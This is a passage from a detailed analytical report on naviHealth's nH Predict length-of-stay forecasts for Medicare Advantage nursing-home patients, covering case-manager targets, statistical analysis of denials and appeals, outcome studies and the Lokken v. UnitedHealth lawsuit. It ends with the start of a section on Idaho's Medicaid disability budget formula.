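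The report gives an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date, along with estimates of the patient's mobility, mental capacity, hours of therapy needed, chance of returning to hospital and need for help at home. Ross and Herman watched a case manager enter the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, and the estimated stay was 17 days.

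Staff ran nH Predict while patients were still in hospital, to judge what kind of care they would need next, and again when they reached the nursing home. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes a January 2022 company presentation that included a sample case in which a staff member used the tool to find the "optimal" placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023 and now uses it only for patients already in a nursing home.

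NaviHealth has not disclosed how the software measures similarity or exactly where its data come from. The company told STAT that nursing homes and other providers had supplied the records over many years, and that the records covered other Medicare Advantage members, including their location and "social vulnerability". It has published no study of the tool's real-world performance and could not cite any peer-reviewed test of the predicted discharge dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the predictions are calibrated.

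Even calibrated predictions would describe how long similar patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost score, made this point to Ross and Herman, noting that the length of a stay depends on whether the patient has family to help, has an accessible home and can pay. Length of stay is thus a proxy for need, as cost was in his study, and many of the records here come from plans that had a financial reason to keep stays short.

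### Who recommends and who decides

The case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are nurses and therapists. They collect the medical records, run the tool and talk to the patient, the family and the nursing home. When a stay comes up for review, a case manager can approve more days or refer the case to one of naviHealth's physician reviewers, usually with a recommendation. Only a physician can deny payment. In February 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 case managers for patients already in nursing homes and about 122 physician reviewers, who also handled admission requests.

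Frances Walter's case shows how an estimate could become part of a physician's decision. Walter, 85, lived alone in Wisconsin and had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth physician cited that figure and asserted that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, go to the toilet or push a walker without help.

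Walter stayed on and contested the decision. Meanwhile, she used up her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law. Walter's stay came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so the targets UnitedHealth later set cannot explain the denial. But a physician had already used the estimate to argue for ending payment.

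### From 3% to 1%

Former employees told Ross and Herman that the estimate was a guide before the purchase and a date to hit afterwards. The internal documents support their account. In 2022, the goal for case managers was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days. One case manager's written goals for 2023 included a variance of "<1% overall".

NaviHealth calculated the variance across all of a case manager's patients. If the tool allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. This is more flexible than a limit for each patient, because a case manager could let one patient stay a week longer than predicted if others left early. The 1% in this example is only an upper limit, so ten patients who stayed a total of 80 days would also have met the target.

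The 2023 document also specified that the 1% included "short stays", in which a patient soon goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home. Including them meant that a relapse could improve a case manager's figures, because a patient who returned to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 would offset 14 extra days in other patients' stays. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth had left them out that year, the new goal was less strict than the change from 3% to 1% suggests.

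NaviHealth had reasons besides profit to want shorter stays. For decades nursing homes had earned more by keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never received. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit that oversaw naviHealth, had earlier campaigned against unnecessary care as Medicare's top clinician. He borrowed from Toyota's production methods, which focus on removing waste, and argued that people would generally rather be at home. One former case manager supported using the tool for the same reason and added that patients at home have a lower risk of infection.

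### Reviews, scripts and appeals

NaviHealth organised much of the case managers' work around the predicted discharge date, telling them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly that day. UnitedHealth Group confirms that the tool helps to set review dates, but says that case managers use their clinical judgment and make the final decision on the schedule. The timing matters because a review is when payment can be ended. If the review falls on the predicted day, patients who need longer must justify a longer stay that day, while an early departure needs no justification.

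According to one training document, case managers were to discuss the prediction twice with the patient and the nursing home's clinicians. They were to raise the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a denial would not surprise anyone, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. They had to log every conversation, and their managers audited the logs.

Another document, updated soon after the purchase, gave case managers answers to nursing homes' objections. If a home did not want to discharge a patient with a feeding tube, the case manager was to point out that the tube had to supply 26% of the patient's daily calories to count as skilled care under Medicare's rules. If a nurse said that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager was to reply, in part, that the forecast was based on a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients across the country, and then ask,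 "Why would this patient be any different?"

A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. The question would do that if asked sincerely, since it gives the nurse a chance to mention stairs without a rail or a husband who cannot lift the patient. It is a weak rebuttal, though, because a comparison adjusted for severity covers only what the database records, and a nurse who thinks a patient is unsafe may well be relying on something else.

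The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a related instruction from April 2022. When providers called about their requests, employees were not to guide them or give them answers to the questions UnitedHealthcare used to decide on admissions. The rule would have made it harder for a hospital to tailor its answers, but it would also have left an honest hospital unsure which facts about its patient mattered.

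Case managers who tried to extend a stay past the predicted date had to explain themselves to their supervisors, and if they tried repeatedly, supervisors asked whether they needed retraining. In 2021 employees covering at least two states complained to one another that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. At least two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior manager at naviHealth later said that the company did not know of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

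The antibiotics are an unusually clear example of information that staff had and the forecast apparently lacked, because a prescription's end date is less open to error than a case manager's impression that a patient looks frail. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a patient whose prescription ran 16 days past a predicted stay of 13.2 days, and the plan did not cover those 16 days.

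Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former case manager to speak under her own name, lost her job in the spring of 2023. She said naviHealth dismissed her for failing to meet her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for missing paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her account suggests that missing the target contributed to her dismissal, but it doesn't show how much.

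Lynch also described a 78-year-old man who could not manage the stairs at home on his predicted discharge date after knee surgery. She thought that Medicare's rules did not support a longer stay. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom, but the nursing home's head of rehabilitation refused to try it.

Appeals also made the target harder to meet, because patients who appealed typically stayed several days longer. At one meeting in 2023, a supervisor showed case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays within a few months. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals. NaviHealth wanted case managers to ask patients why they had appealed, which one former case manager called "almost like a threat". The company replied that it was not trying to intimidate anyone and that it asked to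 learn what problems remained unsolved.

Winning an appeal might gain a patient only a few days. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial nearly always followed. According to naviHealth, a second denial can be legitimate if an obstacle to discharge is gone, for instance because someone has built a wheelchair ramp, or if the company disagrees with the outside body that decided the appeal.

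Until November 2023, NaviHealth required the staff who screened admission requests to refer certain groups, such as permanent nursing-home residents, straight to a physician. It then let staff approve these patients themselves, a change it attributed to an internal review. One employee said that after the rule ended, managers asked staff to log each approval of a permanent resident in a spreadsheet. The employee refused, arguing that the company could not grant discretion and then monitor every use of it. A spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction.

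### The company's account

UnitedHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes decisions. It told STAT that the tool is a guide that helps inform providers, families and other caregivers about the help a patient may need in the nursing home and afterwards. It said that denials are based on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric", and that physicians make every decision to deny payment using those criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The company also said it was false that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It added that it offers to talk to a patient's caregivers before a denial and that patients can appeal.

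A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a case manager missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons, but the company did not apply the target to individual patients' care or judge employees by it alone. UnitedHealth also said that its reviews of clinicians covered many factors, above all the quality of their work and their support for patients.

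The company has kept to this position in court. In its memorandum, UnitedHealth Group says that physician reviewers assess each patient individually, without relying on nH Predict, and that their pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all of the patients' allegations.

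Much of this is consistent with the former employees' accounts. They agreed that physicians made the final decision, and several said the tool helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs. But they objected to how naviHealth applied it. One said it had gone from a way to anticipate the length of a stay to "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

UnitedHealth Group argued that the case managers' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because case managers cannot deny payment. But they can approve it without a physician's review, and a target for total days gives them a reason to approve fewer cases and refer more to physicians. If physicians deny half of the cases they receive, a case manager who refers eight patients a month instead of four causes four denials instead of two, even if no physician has seen a prediction or knows that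 the target exists.

If the physicians applied Medicare's criteria perfectly, the extra referrals would harm nobody who was entitled to stay. The company's defence depends on how good their reviews are, and both Walter's file and the supervisor's remark about unread notes weaken that defence. But these are only two pieces of evidence from a company that handles a vast number of cases. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), called documents about the case managers "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce those on their evaluation, pay and discipline. The court did not require the company to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, and it did not rule on whether the patients' claims are true.

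### How often an honest case manager would pass

The following illustration uses invented numbers to test whether a case manager with accurate forecasts would find the target easy to meet. Its assumptions favour the tool. The predictions are calibrated and average 17 days. The errors for individual patients are independent, with a standard deviation of 8 days. The case manager does not change any patient's care.

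With 25 patients in a month, the predicted total is 425 days and the 1% allowance is 4.25 days, or 0.17 of a day per patient. Chance moves the average stay by much more than that. Its standard deviation is 8/√25 = 1.6 days, about nine times the allowance. For *n* patients, an allowance of *a* days per patient and an average cut of *d* days in each stay, the chance of passing is

Φ((*a* + *d*) × √*n* / 8)

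where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the value. With no cut, this gives Φ(0.106), or 54%. The cut needed to pass 95% of the time is

*d* = 1.645 × 8/√*n* − *a*

| Target | Patients counted | Chance of passing with no change in care | Average cut needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25 (one month) | 63% | 2.1 days (12.5%) |
| 3% | 300 (one year) | 87% | 0.25 days (1.5%) |
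| 1% | 25 (one month) | 54% | 2.5 days (14.5%) |
| 1% | 300 (one year) | 64% | 0.6 days (3.5%) |

Even if a case manager follows clinical need exactly and the forecast is right on average, she will miss the 1% target in nearly half of all months and more than a third of years. Her chance of meeting it twelve months in a row is about one in 1,500. To meet it 95% of the time without shortening any stays, she would have to be measured over about 6,000 patients, or twenty years' work.

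Moving from yearly to monthly review adds nearly two days to the cut that a case manager needs, while tightening the target from 3% to 1% adds only about a third of a day. The presentation that STAT obtained broke the results down by month. A real monthly caseload may be larger than 25. The case manager who entered the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients at once, and 40 in one recent week. If 27 patients at a time each stayed 17 days, about 48 would leave each month, which would raise the monthly pass rate only to 56%.

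Case managers are under pressure to shorten stays because the target sets only an upper limit. A case manager who aims for the forecast will exceed it about half the time, and the 1% allowance is too small to cover the difference. She faces no penalty for falling below it, so if she wants to keep her job, she has to aim for an average stay well below 17 days. A more accurate forecast would reduce the margin she needs, but she would still have to aim low as long as any sizeable error remained.

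The case manager cannot take 2.5 days off every stay, because patients who recover quickly have already gone home. The days have to come from patients who would otherwise stay longer than predicted, about half of all patients. She would meet the target in 95% of months if payment ended on the predicted day for about 60% of these longer-staying patients. If she were reviewed yearly, about 17% would be enough. If payment ended on the predicted day for all of them, the average stay would fall to 13.8 days, as in the first round of the retraining example, and she would almost never miss the target. The surest way to meet it was therefore to treat each patient's predicted date as a limit, because a case manager can reduce her total only by shortening individual stays. This is true even though naviHealth calculated the target over a whole caseload and can truthfully say that it did not apply the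 target to individual patients.

A single patient can exceed the allowance for a whole month. Walter needed at least 21 days more than predicted, which is about five times the 4.25 spare days in a month with 425 predicted days. A single appeal that added four days would use nearly all of them. A case manager could create some room by recording more disability when she ran the tool, since her answers help determine the prediction, but Ross and Herman report no instance of this.

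The target was probably harder to meet in practice than in the illustration. Lynch objected that it made no allowance for patients who caught pneumonia or Covid, and an outbreak in one nursing home lengthens several stays at once. If the errors for patients in the same month had a correlation of only 0.05, the cut needed on monthly review would rise from 2.5 to 3.7 days. Some case managers must also have had patients who were sicker than the data showed. A case manager whose patients needed an average of half a day more than predicted would pass the yearly test only 24% of the time without changing anyone's care. Longer review periods reduce the effect of luck but increase the effect of a consistent error like this.

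The company said the 1% was based on company-wide data. Over 100,000 stays, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.025 of a day, so a calibrated forecast would meet a 1% target practically every time. The target is reasonable as a check on the whole company, but it is a different test when a supervisor applies it to one person's caseload. Lynch said her supervisor did this, and the written goals for 2023 provided for it.

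A fairer limit for individual case managers would depend on how many patients they had. To let a case manager who changed nothing pass 95% of the time, naviHealth would have had to allow a deviation of about 15.5% on monthly review or 4.5% on yearly review. The yearly limit would still help detect waste. A case manager who kept every patient one day too long would exceed it about 70% of the time, but would exceed the monthly limit in only 15% of months.

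## What happened to denials, patients and the lawsuit over nursing-home predictions

If naviHealth's target led case managers to refer more patients for denial, payment should have ended early for more patients. The best-known denial statistics, however, cover prior authorisation, an earlier step in which a hospital asks the plan, before the patient moves, whether it will pay for a nursing home at all. Lipschutz (2026), in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, a brief for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, treats payment that stops too soon as a separate problem, alongside the more familiar complaints about prior authorisation.

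### Refusals of admission, 2019 to 2022

In October 2024, the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents obtained from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth Group's insurance business), Humana and CVS. The staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

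These figures could reflect nH Predict's forecasts, because naviHealth also ran the tool on hospital patients until May 2023. They do not measure the length-of-stay target, because a patient whom UnitedHealthcare turned away never entered a nursing home and so added no days to any case manager's total.

The timing fits that explanation. UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict in July 2019, and the subcommittee found that nursing-home refusals accelerated once naviHealth took over the insurer's post-acute care. But the insurer was also making other changes. In April 2021 an internal committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", which had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. Earlier that year the company had tested a separate model for authorising requests automatically. Reviews became faster and refusals rose. According to the internal committee's minutes,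 refusals rose because the model found evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that is right, some of the extra refusals corrected earlier mistakes.

Refusals can rise steeply without a forecast of this kind, as they did at Humana. Its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients too ill for a nursing home, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. During that period, a senior medical director gave reviewers presentations on how to judge such requests. In one, the director stressed that the hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and urged reviewers to put "surprise questions" to the doctors recommending them. NaviHealth has worked for Humana since 2017, but it does not use nH Predict for these hospitals, according to a sworn statement that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted.

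A steady refusal rate can also be misleading, because refusals still rise if requests do. At CVS the rate for post-acute care hardly moved, but the number of requests it put through prior authorisation rose by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. Requests per member therefore rose by about 12%, and refusals per member would have risen by the same proportion at a constant refusal rate. CVS also started using artificial intelligence in April 2021 to reduce its spending on nursing homes. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, and within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

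Staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations left open what had caused the denials, calling the data "troubling regardless of whether" the decisions came from "predictive technology or human discretion". But they concluded that the insurers appeared to be targeting expensive care on purpose. The refusal rates alone cannot support that conclusion, but the internal documents give it some support. CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities, and it later shelved a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

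### Were 90% of the denials wrong?

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that up to 90% of denials were overturned on appeal, and that the company therefore knew, or should have known, that its forecasts were unreliable. In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health, Dinerstein (2026) traces the figure to appeals that patients won either within the company or before a federal administrative law judge.

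The reversal rate covers only appealed denials, and few patients appeal. Suppose a plan issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 50, and 45 of those appeals succeed, for a reversal rate of 90%. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, we know only that 45 denials were wrong and 5 were right. The other 9,950 could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of all denials that were wrong is anywhere from 0.45% to 99.95%.

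To narrow that range, one has to know who appeals. Let *k* be the number of times likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal than a correctly denied one. Then

odds that an appeal succeeds = *k* × odds that a denial is wrong

A 90% reversal rate means odds of 9 to 1, which gives:

| *k* | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 60 | 13% |

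So 90% is the error rate only if patients with a good case are no more likely to appeal than patients with a bad one. That is unlikely, because a nursing home or doctor who thinks a denial is wrong will often encourage the patient to appeal.

The last row corresponds to a real estimate. According to Dinerstein, the inspector general of the US health department found that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied had met Medicare's coverage rules. Dinerstein warns that reversal rates and error rates differ, but then compares this 13% in a footnote with an "error rate" of 80% for the algorithm, which is a reversal rate. The two numbers are compatible if *k* is about 27.

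The reversals are still evidence against the company. If 90% of appeals succeed, only 13% of denials could be wrong if patients with good cases were 60 times more likely to appeal than those with weak ones. Many patients with good cases are exhausted or confused, or have no relative to do the paperwork, so the true ratio may well be lower and the error rate higher. But a successful appeal does not always mean the denial was wrong. The patient may have sent in new records or got worse in the meantime, and some published reversal rates include partial wins.

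A high reversal rate also bears on the company's main defence, that a physician reviews every denial, because those reviews had already approved the denials that failed on appeal. An insurer loses little by issuing weak denials if hardly anyone appeals. In the example, it has to pay in only 45 cases out of 10,000. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a forecast to drop weak denials before issuing them, or to concentrate denials on patients it predicts won't appeal.

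One estimate concerns payment that ended during a stay, which is closer to what the target affected. Provider's *Seniors Needing Care Struggle to Navigate Medicare Advantage* cites a January 2026 study by Acentra Health, which found that 92% of patients who received a notice ending their coverage still needed skilled care. Acentra decides appeals against such notices for Medicare in many states. If the study drew its cases from those appeals, the 92% is another reversal rate and leaves out notices that nobody contested. A random sample of all notices would avoid this problem.

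### The study of the algorithm's effect

Dinerstein describes one peer-reviewed study of whether patients did worse under nH Predict, which denial rates cannot show. Its results favour the company. The algorithm reduced post-acute coverage by 13%. It had no significant effect on whether patients went to a nursing home, but it shortened their stays, mainly by reducing the number of very long ones. The share of stays over 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, which implies a fall from about 12.7% to 5.6%. Deaths and returns to hospital did not increase. The study's author concluded that an algorithm used in this way "can reduce the use of relatively low-value care".

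The reductions were larger in for-profit nursing homes, which have more to gain from keeping patients longer. This is the best evidence in the study that some of the lost days were unneeded, since there would be less reason to expect a difference by ownership if the algorithm had cut needed and unneeded days alike. The evidence is indirect, though, because for-profit homes may have had more long stays to cut, or may have been less willing to help patients contest a denial.

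The reductions were mainly in long stays, which fits a forecast that acts as a limit, since a general effort to speed up recovery would shorten stays of every length. But long stays would also fall if case managers used the forecast as a guide and questioned only the cases that ran far beyond it.

Dinerstein does not identify the study's author, journal, comparison group or years of data. The years matter most because the 3% goal dates from 2022 and the 1% goal from 2023. A study that used records from 2019 or 2020 would have measured the forecast's effect before either written goal existed, and finding no harm in those years would not show that the stricter regime that followed was harmless. The comparison group matters because plans that hired naviHealth may have changed their networks or admission rules at the same time.

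The finding on admissions is also hard to reconcile with the Senate figures. If nH Predict did not change who entered a nursing home, something else probably drove most of the ninefold rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals. The study may instead cover other insurers or earlier years, or hospitals may have won approval for many patients on a second attempt. The two sets of figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

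KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes naviHealth's website as saying that health plans could "significantly reduce costs specific to unnecessary care and readmissions". A spokesperson told the same outlet that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". Dinerstein's study supports a reduction in care, which Dinerstein judged to be of low value, but reports only that readmissions did not get worse.

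### Medicare Advantage against traditional Medicare

Much larger studies compare patients in private plans with patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) covers 7.3 million people. Those in private plans were about as likely to receive each type of post-acute care, but for fewer days. They had comparable death rates and regained slightly more physical function. Home Health Line's *Study compares post-acute care results among MA, traditional Medicare patients* (2025) reports that patients in private plans had 6.3 fewer days in nursing homes and 3.6 fewer days of home health care. Their readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower and their death rate 0.3 points lower.

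Healthier people tend to choose private plans, so simply comparing their members with people in traditional Medicare would be unfair. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers used the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021 to identify members who would otherwise have been in traditional Medicare, then compared them with similar people who were. This is a much better design, but its result applies to people who joined because of that growth, and they may differ from long-standing members. The researchers also left out anyone who had spent more than 30 days in hospital, and sicker patients may need more care afterwards.

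The gain in physical function is stronger evidence than the unchanged death rate that private plans did not routinely send people home too early. If patients had left before they could walk or dress, their function would probably have suffered. Private-plan patients' stays were shorter than those in traditional Medicare but not necessarily too short, since nursing homes had long had a financial reason to keep traditional Medicare patients longer.

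This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The private plans include insurers that never hired naviHealth, and they differ from traditional Medicare in their choice of providers and how closely they coordinate care. The two years of data also predate the written 3% and 1% goals.

An older study examined a cleaner change in coverage, when Ohio stopped requiring its state retirees to use a Medicare Advantage plan and allowed them to switch. Healthcare Dive reports that under traditional Medicare the retirees went more often to rehabilitation hospitals, which are more intensive and expensive, and less often to nursing homes or home health care. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not change. The researchers asked for more work on long-term health, which is an important gap for nursing-home stays. If the 30 days start when the patient leaves hospital, they end before most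 of the effect of losing a stay's fifth or sixth week could appear.

A less reassuring 2026 study in the *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society* followed more than 270,000 patients in both systems after a stroke or hip fracture. Home Health Line reports that patients in private plans went to rehabilitation hospitals less often. Those with hip fractures were more likely to go to a nursing home instead, and those who had had strokes were more likely to go home with visiting care. Among the stroke patients who went home, deaths within 30 days were 7.1% higher in relative terms.

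That increase could reflect harm, but it could also come from mixing, which complicated the study of the four-hour limit in English emergency departments too. Suppose 1,000 stroke patients go home under traditional Medicare and 2% of them die within 30 days. A private plan sends home 1,000 similar patients, plus 100 sicker ones who would otherwise have gone to a rehabilitation hospital. Of those 100, 4% would die in either place. The death rate among the plan's patients at home is then 24 in 1,100, or 2.18%, which is 9% higher in relative terms, although the plan has caused no deaths. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare all stroke patients in each system, wherever they went.

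The 2026 study also provides little evidence about nH Predict, because naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals. The study covers the choice of care setting, while the target applied to the number of days in a nursing home.

### How an average can hide harm

A study can find no increase in deaths even when a policy has killed people, because the harm may fall on a small group. In the study that Dinerstein describes, the share of stays over 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 710 patients in every 10,000. Suppose, with invented figures from here on, that 10% of all nursing-home patients die within some period, and that losing a long stay raises a patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points. This would cause about 21 extra deaths among the 710, but the overall death rate would rise only from 10% to 10.2%. A study with 10,000 patients in each group would have a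 standard error of about 0.4 points, so it would probably miss the difference. Researchers would need about 310,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A larger study would not reveal harm to some patients if gains for others cancel it out. Suppose that 610 of the 710 patients are better off at home, away from infections, and that each one's risk of death falls by 1 percentage point. The other 100 leave before they are ready, and their risk rises by 6 percentage points. The first group would have about six fewer deaths and the second six more, so the average effect would be about zero and a study of the whole population would correctly report no change.

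The policy could still be improved if case managers were able to recognise the 100 and extend only their stays. The plan would then keep about 86% of its savings and prevent six deaths. Whether they can do so depends on how accurately they assess the facts that the model lacks, and the 1% target discouraged them from trying.

Data on deaths and readmissions also leave out financial harm. Frances Walter, whose case Ross and Herman reported, spent her savings to stay in her nursing home after her insurer stopped paying. A study that tracked only deaths and readmissions would count her as a success, since her covered stay was short and her care continued. Other patients who lose coverage and pay for the remaining days themselves may also stay well because the denial did not shorten their care. The cost then shifts from the insurer to the patient, or to taxpayers once the patient enrols in Medicaid.

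Walter's case does not show that the forecasts did more harm than good. Insurers end payment for a very large number of stays, and reporters hear from the families who suffered, not from those who were glad to have a parent home a week sooner. A better test would compare patients whose payment ended on or near the predicted day with similar patients whose case managers had no target to meet. It would record deaths, falls, physical function and the family's costs over several months.

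### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lawsuit may produce some of the missing evidence. The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, and amended their complaint in April 2024. Dinerstein describes two of the patients as a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle and a 74-year-old recovering from a stroke. Ziegler (2026), in the *Columbia Law Review*, recounts the claims of another plaintiff, Clemens, who owed more than $16,000 for care the insurer would not cover.

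The plaintiffs allege that the companies ended payment on the basis of nH Predict instead of assessing each patient. They do not claim that the software was a defective product. Dinerstein notes that the amended complaint puts more weight than the original on the people who relied on the tool and on the lack of human oversight. A judge examined the evidence in Walter's separate case and ruled for the patient, but there has been no such ruling in Lokken, where the claims remain allegations.

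Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the judge saw a question of whether the company's alleged use of artificial intelligence was consistent with that statement. He did not decide whether the company had broken its promise. He later confined the contract claims to breaches of the terms in those documents.

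In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to begin by examining only whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named patients. If it had not, the company could have sought judgment against those patients before handing over evidence about anyone else. The court refused because the patients were also suing on behalf of a proposed class of other members.

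The order of March 2026 settled a dispute over which documents the company had to produce. Besides the records on case managers' evaluation, pay and discipline, which go back to November 2017, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required:

- policies and training materials for nursing-home claims since January 2017
- documents on what nH Predict was meant to achieve, including whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions
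- any savings on post-acute claims that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth
- reviews of the tool by the company's own AI Review Board
- documents on government investigations into the tool's use in post-acute decisions.

UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it was not yet using nH Predict. The court replied that this was a reason to produce them, since they would show whether incentives, discipline and denials changed after the company adopted the tool. The Senate figures lack that before-and-after comparison. With monthly data on stays and on the goals in force, the plaintiffs' experts could check whether payment ended closer to the predicted day after the goal tightened from 3% to 1%.

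To explain why the earlier records mattered, the court wrote that the Senate report had "confirmed" that the company's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court made no finding in that passage about what caused the increase. The Senate data show the doubling, but they count refusals of admission for all post-acute care, including care in rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. The court accepted in the same order that naviHealth does not use the tool for those hospitals.

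The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The parties still disputed it in September 2026, when UnitedHealth filed its second amended answer denying nearly all the allegations.

Even a full trial might not settle whether the forecast had become a rule. The contract claim depends on who made the decisions, and the company could defeat it by proving that a physician considered and signed every denial. That proof would not show whether the 1% goal had led case managers to refer patients whose stays they would otherwise have extended.

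## Disability care budgets set by a statistical model in Idaho and Arkansas

NaviHealth's forecasts reached patients through case managers who had a target to meet, whereas Idaho's health department made its forecasts the limit on what it would pay. The state's Medicaid programme helps about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, such as autism or Down's syndrome, to live at home or in the community instead of an institution. In 2011 a new software tool predicted what each person's care should cost, and many budgets fell sharply. The best account of the tool is the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action brought by adults in the programme.

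### From questionnaire to budget

Once a year an assessor hired by a state contractor visited each person, talked to a relative or guardian, read the medical records and filled in a six-page inventory of needs. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor also scored a 20-page booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), which rates everyday skills and harmful behaviour. The software turned the results into dollars:

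budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

Some of the amounts were negative. For one plaintiff, K.C., the 2011–12 calculation started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. This came to $30,167.94 before counting her other answers.

The decision does not name the type of model, but this is the form of a linear regression, in which analysts choose the constant and the amounts so that the totals come as close as possible to known past costs. The Idaho Administrative Code's *Adult Developmental Disability Services Prior Authorization* says the method will "correlate" a participant's characteristics, which is consistent with regression. In a simple sum like this, a given answer adds the same amount to every participant's budget. If a man needs lifting and also has seizures at night, the software adds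 the two separate amounts, even if the combination means paying for a second carer.

The person then drew up a care plan whose cost had to fit within the budget. State rules required participants to acknowledge that the budget was "a fixed amount", and a care manager at the department could reject a plan that exceeded it.

According to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News Service, some budgets fell by as much as 42%. Another Courthouse News Service report describes a fall in the "benchmark budget" from $54,965 to $24,476, or about 55%. The lower figure matches K.C.'s constant, so the two amounts are probably the starting points of two formulas. Because a formula with a lower constant can add more for each need, a 55% lower starting point does not mean that anyone's budget fell by 55%.

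### The records behind the formula

The department's analysts began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that did not match any in the department's systems. More than 18% of the remaining records were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a $24 million budget for a single person, and 243 had obviously incomplete payment totals. The analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. They did not find out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the others lacked crucial assessment answers.

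The formula is therefore based on 21% of the original records. The court put the loss at 66%, which fits only if the starting total excludes the first 1,300 records lost.

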